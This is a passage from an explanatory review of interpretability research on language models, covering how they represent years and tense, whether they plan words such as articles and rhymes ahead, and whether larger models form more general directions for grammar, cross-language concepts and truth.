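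The researchers used distributed alignment search to find a direction in OLMo2-7B that controls the tense from layer 4 to layer 22, at the last token of the year. Swapping in a number from a sum such as "732 − 1 + 1789" changed the tense as predicted every time in layer 4, but only 35% of the time in layer 22, so the later layers seem to distinguish years from other numbers. However, the test only checks whether the tense flips. A direction that encoded only "past" or "not past" would pass it, so the result isn't evidence of a timeline with the present marked on it.

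The tense year also fails to carry over to prompts that mention an event instead of a year. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave the two OLMo2 models prompts such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", which refers to 2026. The models favoured the past tense even for events after their training data ended. When the researchers asked for the latest winner or holder of 18 titles and offices, the base models gave an answer that was current in 2023 only 4% of the time and an outdated one 81% of the time. Models with a notion of the present that didn't depend on wording should have done better, although these models may not have known about some of the events.

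### The year a model states

Asking a model for the current year gives a different result. Van Adrichem and colleagues used ten prompts, such as the opening of a story about the current year, and called the average answer the "declarative current year". In the base version of OLMo2-1B, it was 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across prompts. In OLMo2-7B, it was 2016, with a standard deviation of 3.8 years. The larger model was more consistent, but its average was still seven years behind its training data.

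After supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on example instructions and answers, both models gave the year as 2023 for all ten prompts, and their confidence rose from about 6% to between 50% and 60%. This answer came largely from the fine-tuning examples, where 2023 was the most common year. When the researchers added 200 to every year in these examples and retrained the 1-billion-parameter model, it gave the year as 2223. When they left out all examples that contained a number of 1000 or more, its answers were still consistent but settled on 2021. Fine-tuning therefore teaches a model to answer consistently, and the dates in the examples help determine which year it gives.

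The researchers found no common mechanism behind the stated year when they switched off attention or feed-forward blocks at individual tokens in OLMo2-7B. The tokens and layers that affected the answer changed with the wording of the question. The first token of the prompt often had the most influence, even if it had nothing to do with time. For the tense year, the tokens of the year itself mattered most.

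### Changing the year

If a model had one representation of the present, changing it should change both the tense and the stated year. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this with a version of OLMo2-1B that they had fine-tuned with a year in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. They tried 351 target years between 1900 and 2250. The model stated the target year correctly 94.6% of the time, but its tense year matched the target only 1.7% of the time. When the system prompt gave the year as 2041, for example, the model stated 2041 but its tense year was 2024. Across all the targets, its tense year ranged only from 2019 to 2030.

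Those two percentages come from a single small model, and some larger ones did better. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the tense year matched the target 1% of the time at 1 billion parameters, 40% at 4 billion, 31% at 12 billion and 26% at 27 billion. In Qwen3.5, it matched at most 1% of the time at 0.8, 4 and 9 billion parameters, but 36% at 2 billion and 53% at 27 billion. The largest Qwen3.5 model had the best score of all, but scores did not rise steadily with size in either family.

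Editing OLMo2-1B's weights also changed one year without moving the other to match. For eight target years, the researchers edited the weights to link years with different tenses. This moved the tense year to within six years of each target, while the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. When they edited the stated year instead, it matched all eight targets exactly, and the tense year stayed between 2020 and 2023. Fine-tuning on shifted dates moved the stated year to within a year of every target. The tense year partly followed for targets between 2029 and 2058 but went back to 2022 when the target was 2223.

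Models can reason from a date in the prompt when a task requires it. In *Temporal Understanding Under Deictic Frame of Reference*, Zhang and Rayz (2025) gave four models a short history of an organization or person, named a year as the current time, and asked how close a given event was to that year. They replaced the names of people and events with placeholders so that the models couldn't rely on memory. They moved the current year along each history, producing 19,448 pairs of years and events.

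All four models gave their highest ratings to events at the stated present. Ratings fell on both sides, more steeply towards the future. This held even when the researchers shifted the dates in the passage but kept the events in order. For events more than about 50 years from the stated present, Qwen3-30B gave ratings close to zero, as one would expect, while the ratings of Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 mini fluctuated.

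Because the prompt contained both the current year and the dates, a model could do all this by subtraction. The results show that a model can use a date as a reference point, but not that it tracks the present or the passage of time, as some recurrent networks do with internal clocks.

### Does encoding time well help a model reason about it?

A model that represents years in a clear order might calculate better with dates. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026) compares this explanation for models' mistakes with dates with a more mundane one, that models fail because of how they split dates into tokens. Gemma 3's tokenizer breaks the Hausa date "Oktoba 10, 2034" into "O", "kt", "oba" and single digits, so the model has to piece together the month and the year.

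Researchers translated 750 English questions into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa and wrote each in four date formats, some of which used the Islamic or Chinese lunar calendar. The questions covered date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events. They scored how badly each model's tokenizer fragmented the dates. The score rises when the tokenizer splits a year or month, loses a separator, produces extra tokens or departs from a sensible division into day, month and year. They also measured how well a linear probe could read calendar values from the model's activations.

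In English, models with more readable dates tended to answer more questions correctly, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation was 0.75 in Chinese but only 0.10 in Hausa. Models that split dates into more fragments tended to do worse at date arithmetic, with a correlation of −0.97 in Hausa and −0.89 in Arabic, but only −0.17 in English. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that models have seen enough English text to reassemble broken dates, so their accuracy in English is limited by how they represent time. In languages with little training text, models may never learn to reassemble the dates. A regression on 285,000 answers from 19 models supported the same division between languages.

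Some models' scores are hard to reconcile with the Hausa result. Gemma 3 has one of the highest fragmentation scores for ordinary Hausa dates, 0.33, yet its 4-billion-parameter version answered 46.3% of the Hausa questions correctly, second only to GPT-4o. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has a much lower fragmentation score, 0.13, but answered only 2.0% correctly. These percentages cover all three types of question, whereas the correlation is for date arithmetic alone. Several models also share a tokenizer, so they aren't independent cases.

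Size didn't predict accuracy well. Gemma 3 4B averaged 59.2% across the five languages, ahead of Llama 3.1 8B at 57.3% and far ahead of gpt-oss-20b at 20.0%. The prompts included no worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, which may have disadvantaged some models.

Bhatia and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. A model that has learned more about dates could have more readable activations and give more correct answers, even if it never used the ordering that the probe found. Engels and colleagues and Feucht and colleagues tested causation more directly in their experiments on months, by changing the activations and checking the answers.

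The questions used to test models' reasoning about time may be a poor measure of it. They are usually divided into arithmetic, which requires calculating with dates, and semantics, which concerns the order and relations of events. In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time* (2026), Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues tested this division by training six models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on one type of question from one of two collections, TRAM and Test of Time. If each type required a general skill, training should also have helped with the same type of question in the other collection.

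Training on one type of question from one collection raised accuracy on similar questions from that collection by 6.8 to 23.1 percentage points. The improvement barely carried over to the same type of question in the other collection, where accuracy changed by between −3.2 and +1.1 points. In an exploratory run with a 32-billion-parameter model, training on TRAM arithmetic improved accuracy on Test of Time arithmetic by 3.7 points, but the other results showed no consistent pattern.

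Abbood and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate how much each question relied on each of 18 abilities, such as logic, calculation and various kinds of knowledge. Training on questions about time improved the models most on questions that depended on knowledge, even when the researchers had selected the training questions for their logical or numerical demands. They then trained the models on 428 difficult logic and mathematics problems that had nothing to do with time. The models got better at logic and calculation, but their accuracy on questions about time didn't improve.

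Bhatia and colleagues took two thirds of their original questions from these two collections. The link they found between readable dates and correct answers in English may therefore partly reflect each model's knowledge of calendars and events, rather than how well it calculates with its representation of time.

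## Do larger models represent words they have yet to write?

Within one family of language models, the larger ones more often choose a word to fit the word that comes right after it. Planning across a whole line of verse is harder to find, and researchers disagree about which models do it. They disagree partly about what counts as planning, because they can often predict a model's later words from its activations even when the model has planned nothing.

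### Predicting a word is not finding a plan

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to predict the later output of GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, from its activation at a single token. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", for example, the model continues with "New York City". In their best method, they tuned an unrelated prompt to bring out information about later tokens, copied the activation at "in" into it, and checked whether the model still produced "York" after "New". At the best layers, this recovered the token after next more than 48% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple table of which token usually follows which. They tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, so the text was probably more predictable than average.

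*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) looks much further ahead, at properties of the whole response. The researchers trained small nonlinear probes on a model's activations at the end of a prompt, before it had written anything. The probes did better than chance at predicting properties such as the response's length, the number of steps in a solution or which animal would appear in a story. They did better on larger models within each of four model families, with sizes from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, but size didn't predict the scores across families. Dong and colleagues treat successful prediction as evidence that the model has planned its response.

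Hanna and Ameisen reject this inference. A model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on does not need to plan, because it can produce each number by adding 2 to the last one, but a probe could still easily predict its output many tokens ahead. Similarly, a story prompt might make a fox likely to appear in the story without the model having planned one.

Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment with an intervention. Each prompt contained the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. Probes on Llama-3-8B predicted the animal about as well as Dong and colleagues had reported. Hanna and Ameisen then took two prompts that led to different animals and replaced all the activations at the last token of one with those from the other. In every model they tested, this produced the other prompt's animal less than 10% of the time, and usually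 the animal didn't change. The information the probes had found at the last token therefore rarely determined the animal, though the model could still have used information stored at the story's earlier tokens, which the intervention left in place.

### Preparing for later tokens

Activations may also help with later words just because the information used for the current word is still useful. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls this "breadcrumbs" and contrasts it with "pre-caching", in which a model computes information for a later token even though it doesn't help with the current one.

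Ordinary training can reward pre-caching because the error at each token also adjusts how the model computes the earlier activations used to predict it. Wu and colleagues prevented this with "myopic" training, in which the error at each token adjusts only the computation at that token. If a myopic model predicts text as well as an ordinary one, pre-caching contributes little to the ordinary model's predictions.

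They first checked that transformers can learn to pre-cache at all. At each position n, a small model received a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ that was either 0 or 1, and had to output

yₙ = zₙ Σ sin(10xₙ₋ᵢ) + (1 − zₙ)xₙ

where the sum runs over the ten previous numbers. With the switch off, the answer is just the current number. With it on, the model needs ten sines at once, which is much easier if it has already computed one at each earlier position. None of those sines was any use at the position where the model computed it. Ordinary models reached a normalized error between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on how often the switch was on. Myopic models had errors of 0.97 to 1.26, and a model that always answered zero would have scored 1.26.

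Myopic training only slightly worsened small models' predictions on ordinary text, so Wu and colleagues favour the breadcrumbs hypothesis for models about the size of GPT-2. Pre-caching mattered more as models grew, and was no longer negligible in the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also supports the breadcrumbs explanation, this time in Gemma 2. It reports that linear maps trained to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one relied less on a feature the more pre-caching had contributed to it. So the information used to predict later tokens seems to come mostly from features that also help predict the next token.

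### Two conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning as planning that takes place in a model's activations, without the model writing the plan out. They require a representation of a particular later word or concept to do two things:

- **Forward planning:** it causes the model to produce that word later. If the prompt has n tokens, the word has to come at position n + k, with k greater than 1.
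- **Backward planning:** it also causes the model to choose earlier words that lead up to the planned one.

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from naming the city. This would satisfy the first condition but probably not the second, since "is" would be the natural next word whatever the capital was.

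This definition doesn't require pre-caching. A representation of "accountant" that helps a model choose "an" over "a" is useful immediately, so it could count both as a breadcrumb in Wu and colleagues' terms and as part of a plan in Hanna and Ameisen's. Evidence for breadcrumbs therefore doesn't rule out latent planning.

### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

The natural completion of "Someone who handles financial records is" is "an accountant". To choose the right article, a model needs some information about the noun before writing it. Hanna and Ameisen tested this on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, each preceded by one completed example. The right article was "a" in 353 cases and "an" in 105. A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they scored the two articles separately.

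All the Qwen-3 models wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters also wrote "a" in every case that needed "an". The share of correct "an" answers rose at 4 and 8 billion parameters and passed 80% at 14 billion.

In the 14-billion-parameter model's circuit for this sentence, the accounting features are active at "is" and affect the features for "an" partly through other features that promote the word "accountant". The accounting features represent the concept in general and don't seem to be specific to planning, since they also respond to it in texts where no one is about to name an accountant.

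When Hanna and Ameisen zeroed such features in cases the models had got right, the probability of the correct article fell only when that article was "an". Boosting them in cases the models had got wrong greatly raised the probability of the correct article when it was "an" and had almost no effect when it was "a". Since "a" is much more common in English, a model can use it as the default and needs to represent the upcoming noun mainly when the default is wrong.

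A feature for "accountant" might also promote "an" directly, just because the two words often occur together. But when all other features were frozen, boosting the planning features lost its benefit and did harm as often as it helped. The planning features therefore work largely through later features, including those that promote "an".

Another objection is that the model might treat "an accountant" as one long word, so that choosing the article just starts that word. A second task makes this less likely, since few people would call "is 1 dog" a single word. The model is told that there were 5 dogs and 4 of them left, and it has to continue "Now there" with "is 1" instead of "are 1". The models again had features for the number 1, and changing these features affected the verb.

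On this task, the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models failed to choose "is", the 4-billion model scored just below chance, and the 8-billion model was always right. The small models could do the subtraction, because they still gave the right number when the researchers supplied the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog". But they could not use the number to choose the verb that comes before it.

### Partly working plans in mid-sized models

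Planning features also became active gradually as the models grew. Hanna and Ameisen found hardly any for nouns that need "an" in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. At 4 and 8 billion, many were active when the model chose correctly and far fewer when it didn't. At 14 billion, many were active in both cases. Boosting the features in the mid-sized models made "an" much more likely, so these models could already use them to choose the article. They seem to fail partly because they don't activate the features strongly enough.

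Performance depended on instruction training as well as the number of parameters. Versions of Qwen-3 without instruction training were slightly better than those with it at the "an" task from 1.7 billion parameters up, and clearly worse at the "is" task. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the "an" task resembles ordinary web text and the "is" task resembles the mathematics in instruction training.

Language mattered as well. When the models had to choose between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", they never got more than 60% of the "la" cases right, and they had few planning features. Qwen models handle Chinese better. In Chinese, a number usually needs a particular measure word before the noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". When the researchers swapped the planning features between pairs of Chinese sentences, the measure word changed to match in about 20% of cases at the low end, rising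 with model size to 52%, though the test used only ten sentences.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

All these plans extend only one word past the next. A model writing a rhyming couplet could plan a whole line ahead. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave their model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model replied "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of its reply.

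These features affected more than the last word. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which drops the comparison that led up to "rabbit". The researchers also added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the line ended with the added word in 70% of cases. Both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions seem to hold here. But the Anthropic researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they studied. The company also hasn't published the model's size, so we can infer little from the result about how many parameters planning takes.

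Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same mechanism in Qwen-3, using 985 first lines of couplets on 43 topics. The larger models completed more than half of them with an exact rhyme, and the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 60%, or 80% if matching vowels counted. But these models seemed to write most of the second line without planning its ending.

For example, the 14-billion-parameter model completed "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". Partway through the second line, features that mark the approaching end of a line became active. They directed attention back to the end of the first line, which brought over features for the sound "-ayed" that promoted "laid". When the researchers boosted the line-end features too early, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two words early. When the researchers suppressed these features, those same models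 rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets they had originally rhymed.

Next, the researchers weakened the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence that they plan ahead. This rate is fairly good given that they normally rhymed only 60% of the time.

To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen compared the second lines the model wrote with and without the change to its rhyme features. If the new sound is "-ight", for example, a model that plans backwards might write "in the dead of", which makes "night" an easy ending. They removed the last word of each line and asked the model to fill it in, with the new rhyme features still strengthened. The model was about equally likely to produce the new rhyme after either version, so the changes to the earlier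 words hadn't made the new rhyme any easier to reach.

### Steering in prose

Some of the 14-billion-parameter model's couplets did contain signs of planning a few words ahead. For example, a feature for "night" could be active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen strengthened such features in each model while it continued fragments of children's stories. One continuation, "She saw a cat and started to follow it", became "She saw a cat in the night". Strengthening a feature for "dream" produced phrases such as "a recurring dream".

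The larger models produced the chosen word more often and were more likely to adapt the words before it. But at most 10% of the 14-billion-parameter model's continuations contained the word, made sense and led up to it naturally. The result also depended on how strongly the researchers boosted the feature, and they judged by hand whether the earlier words had adapted. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the models plan this way without steering.

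### Do small models plan their rhymes after all?

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion about couplets. They studied 23 Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found signs of both forward and backward planning in all of them, though the signs were weaker in the smaller models.

They steered each model from one rhyme to another instead of looking for individual features. To do this, they added 1.5 times the difference between the average activations for the two rhymes at one token near the end of the first line. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed.

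To test for backward planning, they removed the first line. They also deleted the last word of the second line, such as "trick" in "And stood for years, enduring every trick", and had the model complete the line with no sign that it came from a poem. Every model produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. When the model had written the line under steering, it tended to produce the new rhyme instead.

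This difference in method may explain much of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen's test kept the first line and left the steering on, so a model could get the rhyme from either with little help from the second line. In Maar and colleagues' test, the model had only the second line, which makes the test more sensitive to small hints in the wording.

The average for "-ight" lines may also carry some of the rhyming words' meaning as well as their sound, since words like "light", "night" and "bright" are related in meaning. Steering with it could then make a model write about light, and a line about light is more likely to end in "light" even if the model hasn't planned the rhyme. Comparing rhyme groups with similar meanings would help to separate this explanation from planning.

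Maar and colleagues also steered answers to questions towards a different noun, such as "heart" instead of "eye". All 23 models then used "an" less and "a" more. The smallest Qwen-3 models failed to write "an" in Hanna and Ameisen's test, but the two results are compatible because a steering vector can shift how often a model uses an article even if the model can't reliably choose the right one by itself.

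### Where the rhyme is stored

A model could also rhyme by attending to the first line when it needs a rhyming word. Steering at the last word of that line can't rule this out. The activation there represents the word, so changing it is much like changing the prompt, and any model that rhymes should change its rhyme in response. The line break is a better place to steer because it has no sound of its own. If changing the activation there changes the rhyme, the model must have moved information about the rhyme to that point before starting the second line.

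In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the two positions in 14 models. They first trained linear probes to predict the word that would end the second line. In all three model families, the advantage of probes at the line break over probes at the first word of the second line grew with the number of parameters. In Gemma-3, this advantage rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it was indistinguishable from zero up to 8 billion parameters but clearly positive in the largest models.

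To test whether the models used this information, they then patched activations between pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". The table shows how often the second line took on the other prompt's rhyme when they replaced the activations at one position in every layer.

| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
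| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3 27B relied on the line break for the rhyme. The other models relied on the last word, even those in which a probe could decode the rhyme at the line break. Each figure comes from 100 completions of five pairs of prompts, but the gap between 67% and 7% is too large for the small number of prompts to matter much.

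In Gemma-3 27B, replacing the last word's activation changes the rhyme until around layer 30 of 62, after which replacing the line break's activation does. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads, the parts of an attention block that each separately determine which tokens to read from. Changing what these five heads carried from the last word to the line break switched the rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing the whole activation at the best single layer. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads had no effect.

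Size alone doesn't explain why this model is different. Llama-3 70B is much larger but doesn't use the line break. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break works well in Gemma 2 9B, which is smaller than the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model that scored 0%. Something in the design or training of particular models must matter too, but neither group identified it.

Whether a model uses the line break is also a separate question from whether it plans the line. Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, so their test covers forward planning but not backward planning. A model that takes the rhyme from the last word could still choose its wording to lead up to that rhyme, as Maar and colleagues' results suggest.

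### Why planning might come late

Hanna and Ameisen suspect that models learn to plan only after they have run out of easier ways to improve their predictions. Backward planning is hard to learn because a model needs a separate mechanism for each kind of word. Choosing "an" before "accountant" uses a different mechanism from preparing a rhyme, so a model can have one without the other.

Next-token training may also put little pressure on models to plan. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies "an", so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. Reinforcement learning trains a model on rewards for text it wrote itself, so the model must continue from its earlier choices. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this could put more pressure on models to plan. Researchers could test this by comparing checkpoints of one model before and after such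 training, with the number of parameters unchanged.

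## Do larger models form more general concepts?

A network's concepts could be as fragmented as its planning seems to be. A small model might represent mismatched verbs and misplaced pronouns separately, while a larger one represents both as bad grammar. For grammar, translation and simple facts, larger models' representations do seem to carry over to more contexts. But they still fail in some closely related contexts, and the models compared usually differ in more than size.

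### How to tell a general code from a narrow one

The usual test of whether a concept is general is to train a probe in one context and apply it unchanged in another. Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers. For sentences with singular subjects, correct sentences lie at (1, 2) and incorrect ones at (1, 0). For plural subjects, they lie at (3, 2) and (3, 0). If a probe trained on the singular sentences calls a sentence correct when the second number is above 1, it also works on the plural ones.

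If the two plural positions were swapped, so that correct sentences lay at (3, 0) and incorrect ones at (3, 2), a new probe trained on plural sentences would still be perfect, but the old one would get every plural sentence wrong. High accuracy within each context is therefore no evidence of a shared code. Researchers can also compare the directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second, and would be 0 if the directions were perpendicular.

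Another approach is to count the features that are active in both contexts. Either test can be misleading if something else varies with the concept. For example, ungrammatical sentences are usually improbable, so a probe might transfer well just by detecting improbable text.

### One direction for bad grammar

The broadest comparison of model sizes concerns grammar. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, studied 25 models from five families, with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations for grammatical sentences, did the same for ungrammatical ones, and subtracted:

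θ = μ(grammatical) − μ(ungrammatical)

This kind of probe, called a mass-mean probe, classifies a sentence with centred activation x as grammatical if θ·x is above zero. Li and Kim took the activations from the last layer, at the punctuation mark that ends the sentence.

The probes were trained on 1,600 example sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested on BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of sentence pairs. Each set covers one contrast, such as "These dogs like to jump" against "These dogs likes to jump". A probe succeeded on a set if it was significantly more accurate than probes trained on shuffled labels, by at least five percentage points.

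The number of parameters was the best predictor of the probes' success rate. Probes succeeded on 9 of the 67 sets (13.4%) in Pythia-14m, the smallest model, and on at least 27 in every other model. In Qwen3-14B, they succeeded on 63 (94.0%).

These percentages measure how widely the direction applies, not how accurately it sorts sentences. Guessing is right about 50% of the time, so a probe could count as successful with 56% accuracy. In five of the models with the strongest results, successful English probes averaged only about 67% accuracy.

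All 25 models, even Pythia-14m, gave the grammatical sentence of a pair the higher probability more often than chance. The smallest models can therefore tell many pairs apart without a direction that covers most constructions. In small models, sentence probabilities identified the grammatical sentence more often than probe scores did, by up to 13.4 percentage points. In larger models the probe scores caught up, and in some they were better, by up to 6.9 points. One would expect this if narrow codes come first and a general one develops later. But small models might have a general code in an earlier layer, where Li and Kim didn't look.

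They also trained probes on one construction at a time. For 40 of the BLiMP sets, they tested every probe on every set, which gave 1,600 combinations per model. The success rate ranged from 7.8% in Pythia-14m to 94.4% in Llama-3.1-8B, and parameter count accounted for 59% of the variance between models. Excluding combinations within the same grammatical phenomenon lowered the success rate by only 2.2 points on average. Accuracy was still 6.6 points higher within a phenomenon than across phenomena, and this difference was largest in small and mid-sized models.

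Probability doesn't explain the transfer. Training probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones lowered average accuracy by at most 3.2 points in any model. Plausibility explains little of it, since accuracy was only about one point lower on nonsensical sentences. Grammar probes sometimes detected other properties, such as whether a statement was true or easy to imagine, but they succeeded on 11% of those tests, compared with 56% when both the training and the test concerned grammar.

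The best evidence for a common direction comes from Li and Kim, who took a probe for one construction and removed its component along the average of 26 other grammar probes. The remaining probe no longer separated grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Removing the average direction for truth, plausibility and similar properties had almost no effect. The probes for different constructions therefore seem to work mainly because of a direction they share.

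The study doesn't test whether altering the direction changes the models' word predictions, so the models may not use it when they predict words. The five model families also trained on different texts, so the study doesn't fully isolate the effect of size.

### Concepts shared between languages

If a model has one concept of smallness, the same features should be active when it reads "small", "petit" and "小". In 2025, Anthropic reported that larger models share more of their features between languages. The proportion shared in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku was more than twice that in a smaller model.

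The company's researchers measured this with paragraphs in English and their French and Chinese translations. For each pair of languages and each layer, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. If 40 features were active in English, 30 in French and 20 in both, the overlap would be 20/(40 + 30 − 20) = 40%. Some features are active in almost any text, so the researchers compared this overlap with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs.

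The overlap was low near the start and end of the network, where the model processes the words of a particular language, and higher in the middle. Claude 3.5 Haiku's advantage over the smaller model was especially large for the English-Chinese and French-Chinese pairs, which don't share an alphabet, so shared spellings can't explain the improvement.

The researchers also studied how the model gives the opposite of "small" in three languages. Of the 27 features they grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were among the features that most influenced the answer in all three. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language the question used. The synonym features had to be six times as strong as in the English prompt, so the experiment shows that the features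 can control the operation in any of the languages, but not that they normally do so alone.

English still had a special role, because the shared features for "large" often had a stronger direct effect on the English word than on its translations.

It is hard to say how much of the difference between the two models comes from size. Claude 3.5 Haiku's size is unpublished, and two models are too few to establish a trend. The two models' features also come from separate transcoders, and a transcoder that splits concepts into finer features might show less overlap even if the underlying model shared just as much.

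*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes models trained on different proportions of English and other languages. The models formed shared representations across languages even when no language dominated the training data, so a model doesn't need English as a hub to connect other languages.

Li and Kim trained grammar probes on English and tested them on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Chinese. The results differed greatly between models of similar size. In Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, the probes succeeded almost as often as probes trained on the language itself. In Qwen3-4B and OLMo-7B, they succeeded much less often. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model therefore had a more general code for grammar than the larger OLMo-7B. Li and Kim suggest that Llama's multilingual training helps.

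### A direction for truth

In 2023, truth seemed to be a particularly clear case of a concept that becomes more general as models grow. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama-2 models simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", then plotted each model's activations along the directions in which the activations varied most.

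For comparisons between numbers, the plots looked different at each size:

- **7 billion parameters:** statements clustered by surface details, such as whether they contained the word "eighty".
- **13 billion:** true and false statements separated, but "larger than" and "smaller than" statements did so in opposite directions.
- **70 billion:** both types separated in the same direction.

A code for whether the first number is bigger would produce the pattern in the middle model, because the first number is bigger in true "larger than" statements and in false "smaller than" ones. The largest model seems to have a code that tracks truth in both kinds of statement.

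Probes also transferred better in the larger models. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. As with dates, more training text can't explain the improvement within Llama-2, but extra compute might.

Interventions gave less consistent results. Marks and Tegmark added the mass-mean direction to the activations for false statements about Spanish words, subtracted it for true ones, and checked whether the model changed its verdict. In the table, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model judged false statements to be true as confidently as it did true statements, or the reverse.

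| Direction learned from | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| The same, plus negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

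The larger model has a clear advantage only when the direction comes from both kinds of comparison, probably because the two directions are opposed in the smaller model and partly cancel when averaged. For cities, the interventions worked slightly better in the smaller model.

The last row is a reason for caution, because its direction comes from text that is neither true nor false, yet it worked fairly well in three of the four cases. This may be because true statements about Spanish words are also much more probable than false ones (a correlation of 0.95). But the probes for truth can't just be detecting probable text, because probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some sets where true statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", tended to be improbable.

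*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a language model might learn to represent truth because true statements tend to appear near other true ones, so distinguishing true from false helps the model predict text.

### Where the truth direction stops working

Later studies found that these directions are less general than they first seemed. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe always ranks the false statement higher.

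In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on similar statements but scored close to 0 on negated ones. By the middle layers, it worked on both. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar change across the layers of the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2. A representation can therefore look narrow in one layer and general in a later layer of the same model, so comparisons between model sizes depend on which layers are compared.

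Even in later layers, the direction didn't extend to counting. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, but a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about whether the longer statements were true, but the first probe didn't detect it.

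Results on arithmetic were mixed. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", scored 0.96 on statements about cities. But probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. The model may not have computed the answers to these longer sums, in which case it had no representation of whether they were correct for a probe to detect.

The truth direction also changed with wording. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement about cities made it almost perpendicular to the direction without the question.

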